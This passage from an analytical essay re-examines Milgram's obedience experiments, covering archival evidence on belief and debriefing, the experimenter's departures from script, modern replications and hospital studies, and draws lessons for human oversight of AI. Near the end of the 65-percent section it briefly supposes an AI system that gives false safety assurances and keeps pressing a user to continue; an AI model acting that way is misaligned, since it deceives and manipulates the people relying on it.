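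In the remote condition, the learner made no request at 150 volts and nobody stopped before 300, which is consistent with this idea. If a clear request is what prompts people to refuse, human oversight may be weaker where the overseer never hears from those affected, as when someone working from a list approves an AI system's decisions about loan applicants.

The learner's pain may also seem to have had no effect because the people most troubled by it took the first good opportunity to leave, so only people who were less easily moved heard the later screams. By Burger's figures, 79 percent of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts continued to the end. Packer's pattern could therefore appear even if sympathy for the learner's pain was an important reason for refusing.

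One of Milgram's versions partly tests whether the learner's right to leave was decisive. Before signing the release form, the learner said he would take part only if the experimenter would let him out when he asked. If that right was decisive, stating it in advance should have produced many more refusals. Sixteen of 40 participants still went to 450 volts, compared with 20 of 40 in the version Milgram used as a control. About a quarter of those who refused mentioned this stipulation as a reason, so it mattered to some of them, but a difference of four people is too small to show that it changed the result.

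## What the archives show about belief, pressure and procedure

Milgram's data sheets record the voltage at which each person stopped, but not what the person believed about the man in the next room or what the experimenter said to keep the session going. Both affect how well the experiments support the premise that most people do grave harm when an authority tells them to.

Better evidence on both points comes from Milgram's papers at Yale, which opened to researchers around the mid-1990s. They include hundreds of session recordings, many including the conversation afterward, and questionnaires that participants filled in later.

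### Did participants believe the shocks were real?

In 1968 the psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that Milgram's deception had probably failed. They thought participants would have sensed, if only vaguely, that Yale wouldn't let anyone come to serious harm, so they could safely press every switch. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, quotes an obedient participant who reasoned this way: "you're not going to cause yourselves trouble by actually giving serious physical damage".

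Milgram replied with figures from the questionnaire, which he sent out after the experiments ended. Of those who answered, 80.1 percent said they had fully believed the shocks were real or thought they probably were. His 1974 book gives the answers separately for people who went to the end and people who refused. The last column below is calculated from his counts.

| What the person believed | Obedient | Defiant | Share who obeyed |
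|---|---|---|---|
| The learner was definitely getting painful shocks | 139 | 230 | 38% |
| He probably was, despite some doubts | 75 | 83 | 47% |
| Not sure | 18 | 22 | 45% |
| He probably wasn't | 47 | 28 | 63% |
| He certainly wasn't | 11 | 5 | 69% |

People who doubted that the shocks were real were more likely to continue to the highest level. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) bases a critique of Milgram on this pattern. It draws on 656 questionnaires, 56 percent of them from defiant participants, and on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. For each version of the experiment, Murata compared the average shock level of full believers with that of everyone else. Full believers had the lower average in 18 of the 23 versions. If belief made no difference and each version were a coin toss, they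 would have the lower average in at least 18 versions about once in 190 tries.

Perry told PsyPost (*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, 2019) that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. In Milgram's table, 62 percent of the full believers refused, compared with 48 percent of everyone else, so Perry's figure can't be a comparison of simple rates. It may refer to odds from a statistical model.

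The philosophers and psychologists Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reach nearly the opposite conclusion in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They write that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. In Milgram's table, 74 percent of obedient participants and 85 percent of disobedient ones thought the shocks were at least probably real. "Very similar" is a generous description of an 11-point gap, but Niemi and her colleagues are right that most people in both groups believed the shocks were real.

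Across all versions, 44 percent of the people in the table obeyed. Among those who later said they had fully believed the learner was in pain, 38 percent did. Even if disbelief caused the whole difference, removing it would lower obedience by about six points. Perry and colleagues have good grounds for saying that scepticism raised the totals, but 139 people who fully believed still went to the end.

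The evidence so far comes from what people wrote after they had learned the truth. *Normalizing trust* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2017) instead used 91 recordings of conversations held minutes after the session. Most of the obedient participants justified going on by saying that they hadn't thought the learner was really being harmed. *The Psychologist* points out that these conversations give people's immediate explanations, whereas the debriefing had influenced the later questionnaires.

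The recordings and the questionnaire are about different beliefs, although the recordings sound much worse for Milgram. Participants were asked about painful shocks in the questionnaire but talked about harm in the recordings. Someone can easily think that a man is in pain and that he'll be all right afterwards. The experimenter had encouraged this view by promising that there would be no permanent tissue damage. *A truth that does not always speak its name* (Haslam and Reicher, 2018), a reply to Hollander and Turowetz, describes participants as trusting the experimenter not to let them inflict serious harm.

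A person who continues because a scientist says the shocks are safe has accepted an expert's word about a fact. That looks more like taking bad advice than obeying an order one knows to be wrong. If participants trusted the assurance, they were more like a user who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer than it first appears.

Participants who said they knew the learner was all right may not have been sincere. Anyone who has just given a stranger 450 volts has an obvious reason to say that it never seemed serious, and asking sooner doesn't remove that reason. *Just following orders?*, a 2018 study of the post-session interviews, found that participants also stressed their obedience when the interviewer pressed them to explain themselves. It treats such answers as attempts at justification, not as plain reports of motive. The interviews therefore can't vindicate Milgram's theory either, because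 "you told me to" might also be an excuse.

Other motives could also have distorted the answers. Refusing looks braver if the danger was real, so defiant participants had a reason to overstate their belief. People in both groups may have disliked admitting that a tape recording had fooled them. One would expect the same pattern in the questionnaire whether disbelief led to obedience or obedience led people to claim disbelief, and no further analysis of the same answers can separate these explanations.

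The pain ratings from the remote condition are better evidence that participants believed they were hurting someone. People looking for an excuse could have rated the pain low, yet the average rating was close to the maximum. Some may simply have repeated what the labels on the machine implied, but such a high average seems unlikely if most participants thought nobody was being hurt.

Niemi and her colleagues ask why participants would have been so upset if they knew the shocks were fake, and a man who sweats and trembles during the session isn't doing so to excuse himself later. But his distress only shows that he wasn't sure the shocks were fake. Russell quotes one participant who first suspected that the learner wasn't the one yelling and then became "kinda convinced maybe it is him". Screams are also unpleasant to hear even when one doubts them. Calm doesn't prove disbelief either. Milgram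 reported that in pilot sessions where the learner didn't protest, people went "blithely" to the end although the experimenter had assured them that the shocks were real.

Some of what participants did is better evidence that they believed the shocks were real than how they looked. Milgram describes people who tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read out the choices. Others, in the telephone version, secretly gave weaker shocks than they were told to. Someone confident that the shocks were fake would have had little reason to do either. We can't tell from this behavior how many of the people who reached 450 volts believed the shocks were real, but it rules out the idea that the deception was obvious to everyone.

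Russell thinks Milgram and his critics both set the wrong test. He and Robert Gregory have argued that participants only had to be unsure whether the shocks were real, because going on then meant gambling with another person's safety. His best example comes from the version in which the learner was a friend or relative. One participant said he didn't believe the shocks were real, and the experimenter replied that in that case he might as well finish. The man still refused, saying "I can't take that chance".

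This is persuasive as a moral point, since a suspicion that the shocks are fake is a poor reason to keep pressing the switches while someone begs to be let out. But it also changes what the experiment measured. A person who thinks there is one chance in ten that the learner is suffering takes a much smaller risk than a person who is sure of it, yet Milgram scored both the same if they reached 450 volts. On Russell's reading, the 65 percent were willing to risk harming a stranger on an expert's assurance, and an unknown share of them thought the risk was small.

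In an undated note, Milgram proposed settling the matter by paying volunteers $100 to be real learners, after fully warning them that they might receive extremely painful shocks of up to 450 volts. He guessed that this would make little or no difference to the results.

### Did the experimenter keep to his script?

In 1995 the psychologist John Darley noticed that the experimenter strayed from his scripted prods even in the excerpts printed in Milgram's book. He concluded that the experimenter had seen his job as saying whatever would get the teacher to continue. Researchers have since compared the script with the tapes.

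The oddest departure from procedure comes from the voice-feedback condition, the first version in which teachers heard the learner's spoken protests. Gibson (2013), in *The last possible resort*, found three sessions in which John Williams, who played the experimenter, left the room as though to check on the learner. In the first, on 22 August 1961, a participant said after the 120-volt shock that he didn't want to be part of this any more, and then that he would go on only if the learner agreed. Williams tried several prods without success, then went out for less than a minute. When he came back, he said that the learner seemed "willing enough to go on", and the participant read out the next question.

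Later that evening a recorder picked up Milgram and Williams discussing the trick. Milgram agreed that Williams could use it, but only if all the prods had failed and the participant specifically asked about the learner. Williams's report then had to match the learner's protests on the tape at that point. Williams used the trick twice more that month and broke these rules both times, leaving before he had tried the fourth prod and without a clear request to check. He told one participant that the learner was "perfectly capable of continuing", and the other that the learner didn't seem particularly eager but that they must go on.

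What followed is hard to call obedience, because a teacher who hears that the learner is willing has a new, false reason to continue. Milgram never mentioned the trick in print, and he seems to have dropped it. When a woman made a similar request the following April, Williams told her that he couldn't have any contact with the learner except through the microphone.

The trick had almost no effect on the published result, because all three participants refused later. Gibson calculates that if they had stopped when Williams left the room, the average stopping point in the voice-feedback condition would have fallen from 24.53 to 24.25 on the 30-switch scale. The number of obedient participants would have stayed at 25 out of 40.

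Smaller departures were common. *Developing psychology's archival sensibilities* (Gibson, 2017) compares the tape of one session with the transcript in Milgram's book. The participant, a medical technician whom Milgram called Gretchen Brandt, refused to continue after 210 volts. In the book, she makes a series of calm objections and the experimenter answers with lines close to his script. On the tape, they interrupt each other. Williams, the experimenter, skips the first prod, splices others together and insists repeatedly that the shocks aren't dangerous, which is a stronger promise than the scripted line that they cause no permanent tissue damage. When he tells her she has no other choice, she answers that they do have a choice. He then backs down and explains that if she won't continue they will have to stop the experiment, a concession Milgram left out of the book.

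The omission makes the experimenter look more rigid than he was. It also hides that a participant who challenged the fourth prod, the harshest order as worded, could find out that it was a bluff.

Other changes made it harder for participants to leave. Brannigan says the writer Gina Perry spent four years on the archive and listened to 140 recordings of the experiments. Russell reports her finding that Williams grew less disciplined over time. In the early versions, he ended the session once a participant had refused the fourth prod. By the spring of 1962, in the only version with female participants, he insisted 26 times that one woman continue. Gibson has also identified five prods that appear in none of Milgram's publications.

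These extra prods are a more serious problem than the trips out of the room, because they affect the scoring. Under the published rule, someone who held out against all four prods counted as defiant. If Williams kept prodding instead, that person could still go on to 450 volts and count as obedient. This error can only raise the obedience rate. It probably had little effect on the first versions, where Williams stuck to the limit, and more on later ones. If the women faced more pressure than the men, that would undermine the common textbook conclusion that men and women obey equally, which is based on both having a rate of 65 percent in equivalent versions.

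In *Please continue*, however, Kaposi tried to account for everything the experimenter did in 140 recorded sessions and found almost no aggressive coercion. The mildest prod, "Please continue", was far more common than all the others combined, and participants almost always went on after it. When the experimenter did argue, participants tended to quit at once.

The experimenter said "Please continue" at the first sign of hesitation, when many people needed only a small push. He argued with people who had already refused the milder prods, and most of them would probably have quit whatever he said. These results therefore don't show that polite requests work and arguments backfire. To compare the prods fairly, an experimenter would have to choose between them at random.

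Kaposi describes a woman who has just given 405 volts and heard nothing back. She asks whether the learner is all right, and the experimenter answers "Please continue". Kaposi thinks the experimenter is both ignoring her worry and telling her that worries have no place in the conversation. He calls the repeated phrase a kind of violence against the participant. His account of the exchange is more convincing than his interpretation of it. An experimenter who won't answer a question does leave the participant with nobody to consult, but the tapes can't show what this did to her.

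Participants resisted more than the word "obedient" suggests. The sociologist Matthew Hollander transcribed recordings of 117 participants, according to The Psychologist, and identified six ways of resisting. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'* lists them: falling silent or hesitating, groaning or sighing, laughing uncomfortably, talking to the learner, raising concerns with the experimenter, and openly trying to stop, which Hollander calls a "stop try". People who went to 450 volts resisted in some of the same ways as people who refused. Milgram's two categories therefore don't distinguish someone who protested for half an hour before reaching 450 volts from someone who got there without hesitating.

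Pressure was also part of the design. Russell traces how Milgram used his pilot sessions to build what he called "the strongest obedience situation", because he expected that a low rate of obedience would interest nobody. The gradual steps, the payment and the prods made it harder to stop, and the wall between the two rooms made it easier to go on. There is nothing improper in building a strong situation to study its effects, but the resulting percentage describes obedience in that situation, not how often people obey harmful orders in general.

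### What Milgram told participants afterwards

Most of Milgram's participants didn't learn before going home that the shocks were fake, and about 600 people left the laboratory thinking that they had given someone real ones. Readers naturally assumed that everyone had been told, because Milgram (1963) headed the passage about the end of the session "Interview and dehoax". Perry found that full, honest debriefings began only with the nineteenth version in Milgram's original numbering. Before that, as Russell summarises the evidence, the staff apparently told most people that the machine was made for mice and small rats, that its alarming labels applied to those animals, and that the learner hadn't been in as much pain as he seemed to be.

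Milgram feared that word would spread around New Haven and spoil the experiment for later volunteers. One worried participant searched the obituaries for the learner's name. In some sessions, without Milgram's knowledge, the experimenter failed to give even the false reassurance.

In his 1974 book, Milgram no longer used the word "dehoax". He wrote that at the very least every participant learned that the victim "had not received dangerous electric shocks". This is carefully worded, since a person could hear that the shocks weren't dangerous and still believe they had been real.

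This is a serious ethical failing, and it gives readers a reason to check Milgram's other descriptions of his methods against the archive. It didn't affect the obedience rates, since each session ended before the debriefing began. If anything, the secrecy made the rates more trustworthy, because later volunteers were less likely to have heard that the shocks were fake.

Milgram also published his results selectively. His book leaves out the version in which the learner was a friend or relative of the participant, though in his private notes he called it as powerful a demonstration of disobedience as one could find. Russell suspects that he feared ethical criticism, since one of the pairs was a father and son. Because of the omission, readers could not know for decades how strongly a personal tie could protect the learner.

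### Did obedient participants follow the procedure?

Each shock was part of a five-step cycle in which the teacher had to read a question, judge the learner's answer, announce the voltage, give the shock and read out the correct answer. In *From legitimate to illegitimate violence* (*Political Psychology*, 2026), David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked how well teachers kept to this cycle in 136 complete recordings from four versions of the experiment that closely resembled the baseline.

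*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that researchers counted two kinds of violation. A teacher could skip a step, such as announcing the voltage, or carry out a step in a way that defeated its purpose, such as reading the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't hear it. Reading over the screams was the most frequent violation in obedient sessions, and it almost guaranteed another wrong answer and another shock.

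On average, obedient participants broke the procedure in 48.4 percent of their cycles, and none completed the session without a violation. Participants who later refused broke it in 30.6 percent of the cycles they completed, and several followed it perfectly until they stopped.

The comparison doesn't establish that the people who refused were more conscientious all along. Kaposi and Sumeghy sensibly counted only the part of each defiant session in which the person was still giving shocks, but this doesn't match the two groups by stage. In both groups, violations were rare early in the session, rose steeply once the learner began to protest, and stayed high after he fell silent. Most of an obedient session took place during those later stages, and people who refused missed some or all of them.

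An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every participant, obedient or defiant, breaks the procedure in 20 percent of cycles up to 150 volts and in 60 percent after that. Someone who goes through all 30 switches would average about 47 percent, and someone who quits after 210 volts would average about 31 percent. These averages are close to the real figures, even though the two people break the procedure at the same rate for as long as both are taking part.

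The comparison of flawless sessions has a similar problem, because longer sessions give people more opportunities to make a mistake. If a person has a 90 percent chance of completing any one cycle correctly, the chance of ten perfect cycles in a row is about 35 percent, but the chance of 30 is only about 4 percent. The overall averages therefore can't show whether the people who went on to refuse were already more careful. A fairer test would compare the two groups over the same switches, for example the first ten.

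The finding about the obedient participants doesn't depend on any comparison. They kept pressing the shock switch while no longer running the memory test properly, and the experimenter rarely corrected them. Kaposi and Sumeghy take this to mean that the supposedly scientific setting had collapsed. In their view, this left unauthorised and senseless violence, which the experimenter approved by staying silent. They suggest that participants were trapped in a situation where the stated rules no longer applied but they were still expected to give shocks, and that this amounted to coercion.

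Stress and divided attention could produce much of the same pattern. The teacher had to keep track of the list, the voltage and the answer while a man screamed through the wall. People under strain drop the steps that seem least urgent, and someone desperate to finish the session will read the next question without waiting for quiet. Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that the recordings don't show whether anxiety, forgetfulness or a deliberate way of coping caused the violations.

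This explanation may still hold for the last stage of the session, when violations stayed high even though there were no more screams to distract the teacher. By then the learner had stopped responding, and the teacher may well have feared that he was unconscious or dead. Some steps had also lost their point, such as reading the correct answer to a man who no longer replied, so a teacher who left that out had not necessarily given up on science.

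The coercion reading also relies heavily on the experimenter's silence. Williams, the actor playing the experimenter, had the task of finding out how far people would go, so he had no reason to care whether they read out the correct answers. Participants couldn't have known this, and some may have taken his silence as permission to hurry. Others may not have noticed that they had skipped anything. One way to test whether his silence mattered would be to look at the few occasions when he did correct a mistake. If participants then became more careful, or more willing to refuse, it probably did.

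Whatever the cause, these people followed the one instruction the experimenter enforced and neglected the others. That makes it hard to see them as diligent research assistants who continued because they wanted the study to succeed.

### Back to the 65 percent

Two of these findings make the 65 percent figure a less reliable measure of obedience. The first is disbelief, which probably has a modest effect. In Milgram's questionnaire, the odds of going to the end were about 23 percent lower among full believers than among respondents as a whole. Reducing the odds by the same proportion in a version with 65 percent obedience gives about 59 percent. This rough calculation takes people's answers at face value, so the true correction could be larger if many people hid their doubts, or close to zero if the doubts were excuses.

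Nobody has worked out how much the experimenter's extra prods increased obedience. Someone could estimate this for the sessions that survive on tape by counting each participant as defiant once they had refused four prods in a row. Until then, the early versions from August 1961 are safer to cite, and the version with women is the least safe.

The false debriefings, the three trips out of the room, the broken procedure and the participants' trust in the experimenter's assurances don't change the percentage who obeyed, but the last two change how to describe what those people did. About six in ten kept giving shocks they thought were probably painful, after a scientist had promised no lasting harm and brushed aside their questions. This fits the archive better than Milgram's account, in which people knew they were hurting someone badly and did it because they were told to. A comparable AI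 system would be one that gives false assurances about safety and keeps asking the user to go on.

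## Repeating the experiments, in the laboratory and in hospitals

Milgram ran his experiments more than 60 years ago, and nearly all of his participants were men, most of whom lived in or near New Haven. The argument about AI depends on the result holding for other people today, in the places where they work and make decisions.

Older repeats seem to support this premise. *The prescriptive power of the television host* (Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé, 2012) cites a review of research using Milgram's method, *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999), for the claim that researchers had repeated the experiment with more than 3,000 people from 12 countries and got the same results every time. That claim overstates the consistency, because full obedience in Milgram's own versions ranged from nobody to 37 people in 40. Most of this work is also at least 40 years old. Evidence about people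 today has to come from designs that an ethics board will accept, and most of those end the session early.

### Burger's stop at 150 volts

Burger based his design on the version that Milgram called his new baseline, in which 33 of 40 men continued after the learner first demanded to be let out, at 150 volts. Of those 33, 26 (79 percent) went all the way to 450 volts. Burger reasoned that someone who continues past the demand will probably continue to the end. An experimenter can therefore stop the session there, spare the participant the screaming, and still estimate how many would have finished. Miller, in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, calls this the "150-volt solution" and thinks it could revive a field in which there had been almost no research for decades.

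Econlib, an economics website, quotes Burger's paper on the other precautions he took. He screened volunteers in two steps to exclude anyone who might react badly. He told participants at least three times, twice in writing, that they could leave and keep their $50. The sample shock was 15 volts instead of Milgram's 45. The experimenter was a clinical psychologist who was told to stop at any sign of excessive stress. The learner walked in within seconds of the end to show that he was fine.

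After pressing the 150-volt switch and hearing the learner's demand, a participant could refuse to continue or begin reading the next question. The experimenter stopped everyone who began. In the main condition, 28 of 40 people (70 percent) began, compared with 82.5 percent who went on at the same point in Milgram's version. The difference was not statistically significant.

The two rates could still differ. With 40 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points more obedience in Burger's study to about 30 points less. His result is therefore consistent with either no change since the 1960s or a large decline.

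Elms, who called the design "obedience lite", gives three reasons why it may have made people look more obedient than they are. Burger turned away volunteers who had heard of Milgram's studies, and some of them might have been the most likely to refuse. The screening for distress probably removed other potential refusers. The weak sample shock may also have led participants to think the machine wasn't very dangerous. But the repeated reminders that people could leave with their money should have made refusing easier. Nobody knows which effect was larger. Excluding people who had heard of Milgram matters most for a claim about the general public, since many people who use AI have heard of him.

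### From 150 volts to 450

The 28 participants behind Burger's 70 percent figure had begun to read another question after hearing the learner ask to be released, but they had not given another shock. They would have had to press the 165-volt switch only after another wrong answer. The result therefore does not show that 70 percent of people would still go to the end.

Suppose all 28 would have pressed it. In Milgram's version about one in five of those who passed 150 volts quit later, so the estimate for 450 volts is 70 percent of 79 percent:

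0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55

About 55 percent would have reached the end. Both figures come from small groups, and allowing for chance in each gives a range of roughly 42 to 72 percent.

Even this range assumes that people haven't changed since Milgram's experiment, at least in how they respond to the last 20 of the 30 switches, because the 79 percent comes from 33 of his men. A repeat should test that assumption. The final rate would be 35 percent if only half of today's participants who passed 150 volts went on to finish, and about 67 percent if 95 percent of them did. We can't tell from Burger's data which is closer to the truth.

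Many of Milgram's participants quit after 150 volts, Burger's cut-off. In the new baseline condition, seven of the 14 men who refused did so after that point. In the remote condition, all 14 refusals came later, so stopping at 150 volts would have made obedience appear complete.

Burger argued that sudden changes of mind were unlikely because each shock is only slightly stronger than the last and people like to act consistently. This is reasonable for the voltage, but the learner's behavior doesn't change in equal steps. In the remote condition, five men refused to go further as soon as the learner pounded on the wall. In Burger's version, the screams and the final silence would have come after the cut-off. Elms thinks that leaving them out removed the most distinctive part of Milgram's experiment and most of its relevance to real atrocities.

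Nobody in Burger's study thought they had given more than 150 volts, and Burger wrote that only a full replication could settle the matter. Econlib quotes this caution but still concludes that the typical person is "ready and willing – though not eager – to do great evil".

### Ten switches in Poland

A team at SWPS University in Poland has used a shortened procedure in a series of experiments. The first, reported in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017), tested 80 people with ten shock levels. Smith (2017) reports in *New Milgram replication in Poland* that the participants were 18 to 69 years old and that 90 percent of them pressed all ten switches. In a press release from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Grzyb said that "a striking majority of subjects are still willing to 'electrocute' a helpless individual".

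Smith also writes that the tenth switch was labelled "450 volts", which would mean that nine in ten people gave the maximum shock. This is probably a mistake. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) gives a fuller account of the team's procedure. It describes a generator with Milgram's 30 switches, of which the tenth is 150 volts, and the session ends at that switch.

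The setting in that account is close to Milgram's. An actor of about 50 plays a psychology professor, the participant feels a 45-volt sample shock, and the professor can use the same four prods. The learner has to memorize pairs of syllables. He grunts at the first three shocks and then cries out in pain, more loudly each time. But he never demands to be released, because the researchers cut that line to reduce stress.

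This cut undermines the case for stopping at the tenth switch, because Burger chose that point, 150 volts, for the learner's demand. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reports that people were most likely to refuse there. The nearest comparison in Milgram's work may be the remote condition, where all the refusals came later, although the Polish learner does cry out. A 90 percent obedience rate at the tenth switch is compatible with many people refusing afterwards.

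In *Authority Knows No Gender*, the same team (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025) again tested 80 people, half with a woman as the professor and half with a man. The woman got 88 percent to press all ten switches and the man got 90 percent, a difference of one person in groups of 40. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, adds that the number of prods didn't differ either.

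The researchers suggest that people respond to the role of professor and pay little attention to who fills it. That may be right, but the laboratory result is weak evidence for it, because the 95 percent interval runs from about 12 points more obedience to the woman to about 17 points more to the man. In a second study, 793 people read about the situation online and said when they would stop, and the professor's gender again made no difference. The larger sample helps, but Milgram had already shown that people are bad at predicting what they would do at the shock generator.

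Very little changes the obedience rate in this series. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2017), participants who expected to swap places with the learner obeyed as much as the others. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) moved some sessions out of the university and presented some as marketing research, and neither change had a significant effect. The team has also replaced the professor with a robot.

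Obedience may be that stable, or the session may end before most of the people who would refuse have had a reason to. If nine in ten people comply in every version, there are few refusals to compare. Detecting a drop from 90 to 80 percent would take about 200 people in each group, and the groups in the gender study had 40. Milgram found large differences between his versions, but he let people continue to the end.

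### A game show and a virtual learner

Beauvois and colleagues rejected the 150-volt limit as "more comfortable than rigorous". In their view, the willingness to harm another person is immoral however much suffering follows. They ran the full voltage sequence in a television studio instead of a laboratory.

The 76 participants, all from the Paris area, thought they were helping to test a new game show. Each received 40 euros and could win nothing more. About 100 people sat in the audience, and a weather forecaster from national television was the host. The contestant, an actor out of sight in a closed chamber, had to remember 27 word pairs and got 24 of them wrong. For each mistake the participant gave him a shock, starting at 20 volts and rising to 460. He grunted, then cried out and begged to stop, and fell silent after 420 volts.

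The host's prods were similar to Milgram's, but one of them was "Go on, we are taking all responsibility for this", an assurance that was not in any of Milgram's four scripted prods. As a fifth prod, she could ask the audience to urge the participant on.

In the standard condition, 26 of 32 people (81 percent) went to 460 volts, compared with 62.5 percent in Milgram's comparable version, though the gap could be due to chance. This result is the best modern evidence that a majority will complete the full sequence, and the host had no scientific standing. But participants also had good reason to doubt the danger. They might well have assumed that a television company wouldn't electrocute a man in front of a live audience, just as Milgram's critics thought people would trust Yale not to.

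The researchers also tried to lower obedience. In one version, a production assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and called for the game to stop because it was immoral. The host brushed her aside, and 14 of 19 participants still went to the end. Burger had his other 30 participants first watch another teacher refuse, which had no significant effect either.

When two fellow teachers refused in Milgram's experiment, only 4 of 40 people continued to the end. The modern studies used only one dissenter, and the dissenter in the French study wasn't doing the same job as the participant, so their results don't contradict Milgram's. But they suggest that one objecting colleague may not be enough to get someone to refuse, which matters to anyone who plans to have two people check an AI system's decisions.

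Removing the person in charge had a clearer effect. When the host left the stage at 80 volts and told the players to continue alone, only 2 of 7 participants reached the end. With so few people, the 95 percent interval runs from 8 to 64 percent. The researchers also added this version late and tested it on the remaining participants. But the result is consistent with Milgram's telephone version, where 9 of 40 obeyed.

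*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) avoided deception. At University College London, participants wore 3D glasses and faced a life-sized animated woman who they knew was a computer character. She made 20 mistakes, and each time they had to turn up the voltage and give her a shock. She protested, and after the nineteenth shock her head slumped and she stopped responding. The experimenter told participants who hesitated that it was best for the experiment to continue but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

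Of the 23 people who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 shocks. Another 11 saw her only for a few seconds at the start and then received her answers as text, without protests, and all of them finished. Three of the six who withdrew did so at the last shock, after she had gone silent, so an early cut-off would have missed their withdrawals.

The researchers left out three people from the visible group. One had stopped after five shocks, one had planned to leave early because she knew Milgram's work, and one had given a false age. Including them would lower the completion rate from 74 percent to between 65 and 69 percent, assuming the woman did leave early.

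Pressing a button when you know that nobody will feel a shock is not doing harm, so these rates provide little evidence about the second premise. Slater and colleagues state that they mainly wanted to know whether people would react to the scene as if it were real, rather than whether they would obey. In many ways participants did react like this. Average heart rate in the visible group rose from 70 to 78 beats a minute. When the woman failed to answer near the end, participants typically waited 23 seconds before declaring her wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Two admitted stressing the correct answers to help her. *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*, by Gonzalez Franco and Slater, describes a later virtual version in which 85 percent completed the task and participants again hinted at the right answers with their voices.

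The London results weaken the argument that Milgram's teachers must have believed the shocks were real because they trembled and some tried to help the learner. The London participants also showed stress and tried to help, although they knew the shocks were fake. Such behavior is still more likely from someone who believes a man is suffering, but it can't prove that they believe it.

| Study | People | Session ended after | Result |
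|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram's new baseline, for comparison | 40 | 450 volts | 33 went past 150 volts; 26 reached 450 |
| United States, 2009 | 40 | 150 volts | 28 ready to go on (70%) |
| Poland, 2017 | 80 | Tenth switch | 90% pressed it |
| Poland, 2025, female experimenter | 40 | Tenth switch | 88% pressed it |
| Poland, 2025, male experimenter | 40 | Tenth switch | 90% pressed it |
| France, game show, 2012 | 32 | 460 volts | 26 reached it (81%) |
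| London, virtual learner visible, 2006 | 23 | 20 shocks | 17 gave them all (74%) |
| London, virtual learner hidden, 2006 | 11 | 20 shocks | 11 gave them all (100%) |

The American and Polish studies replicate the early part of Milgram's result well. Most people in a similar laboratory still obey through the first ten switches. None of these studies tested the other 20 switches in a scientific laboratory with people who might believe the shocks were real, so the modern evidence for that part of the sequence comes from one game show.

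### Orders on a hospital ward

A harmful order given in a real workplace is a better guide to life outside the laboratory than an order to give electric shocks. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested this kind of order in American hospitals and published the results in 1966. A stranger telephoned a nurse on duty, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. The drug was made up and the capsules were harmless, but the nurses didn't know they were in an experiment.

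Of 22 nurses, 21 prepared the dose and were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* lists four reasons they should not have complied: the caller was unknown, the order came by phone, the ward had no authorization for the drug, and the dose was double the maximum. Hofling's team also described the situation in writing to other nurses and to nursing students, and nearly all said they would refuse.

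In 1977 Rank and Jacobson published a second test, with very different results. The drug this time was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they could talk to their colleagues. *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision notes from Get Revising, reports that 2 of 18 nurses obeyed. Simply Psychology adds that the nurses knew the doctor.

A fall from 95 percent to 11 percent is far too large to be chance, even with such small groups. Deference to a doctor's authority alone doesn't explain it, because nurses should then have obeyed a doctor they knew at least as often as a stranger on the phone. The second group could check the order, since they knew what a normal dose of Valium was and could ask the nurse beside them whether the order made sense. The first group could only compare the order with the label, and the caller presumably knew more about the drug than they did.

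The comparison can't show which change mattered most, because the drug, the doctor and the chance to consult all changed together. Eleven years had also passed, and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors.

Hofling's 95 percent also mixes two kinds of behavior. According to Simply Psychology, only about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high. Those who noticed and carried on were doing something like obeying, though some may have thought the doctor had a good reason. The rest saw no problem to object to. This also makes the written survey a poor comparison, because a description on paper draws more attention to the dose than a busy shift does.

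The nurses who missed the overdose most resemble an AI user who accepts a wrong answer without checking it. A hospital system that recommends a dose of an unfamiliar drug to a nurse working alone would put her in much the same position as Hofling's nurses. If she knows the drug and has a colleague nearby, Rank and Jacobson's study is a better guide. In that study, 16 of 18 nurses did not follow the order.

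## Why participants went on: the competing explanations

The third premise of the argument about AI is that people go on because they yield their judgment to authority. Milgram's agentic state is one version of this idea. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject this idea and argue that participants used their own judgment and went on because they believed in the research. They call this engaged followership. Other researchers think many participants wanted to stop but couldn't find a way to.

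The explanations make different predictions. If participants were in an agentic state, they should feel less responsible for their actions and obey a plain order at least as readily as a request. If they were engaged followers, they should obey more when they care more about the research. If they were stuck, more of them should stop when stopping is easier, whatever they think of the experimenter or of science.

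### The agentic state

Critics of Milgram's theory often point to how upset the participants were. A participant who has handed over responsibility should have little reason to tremble, argue with the experimenter or try to help the learner. The theory allows for such strain, but that makes it hard to test. If calm and distressed obedience are both signs of the agentic state, nothing an obedient participant does can count against the theory. A fair test would have to measure participants' sense of responsibility separately from their obedience and distress.

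After the session, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, themselves and the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's theory in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that participants who refused held themselves mainly responsible, while obedient participants gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. That difference is in the direction Milgram would expect, but people who saw themselves as mere instruments should have assigned themselves very little responsibility.

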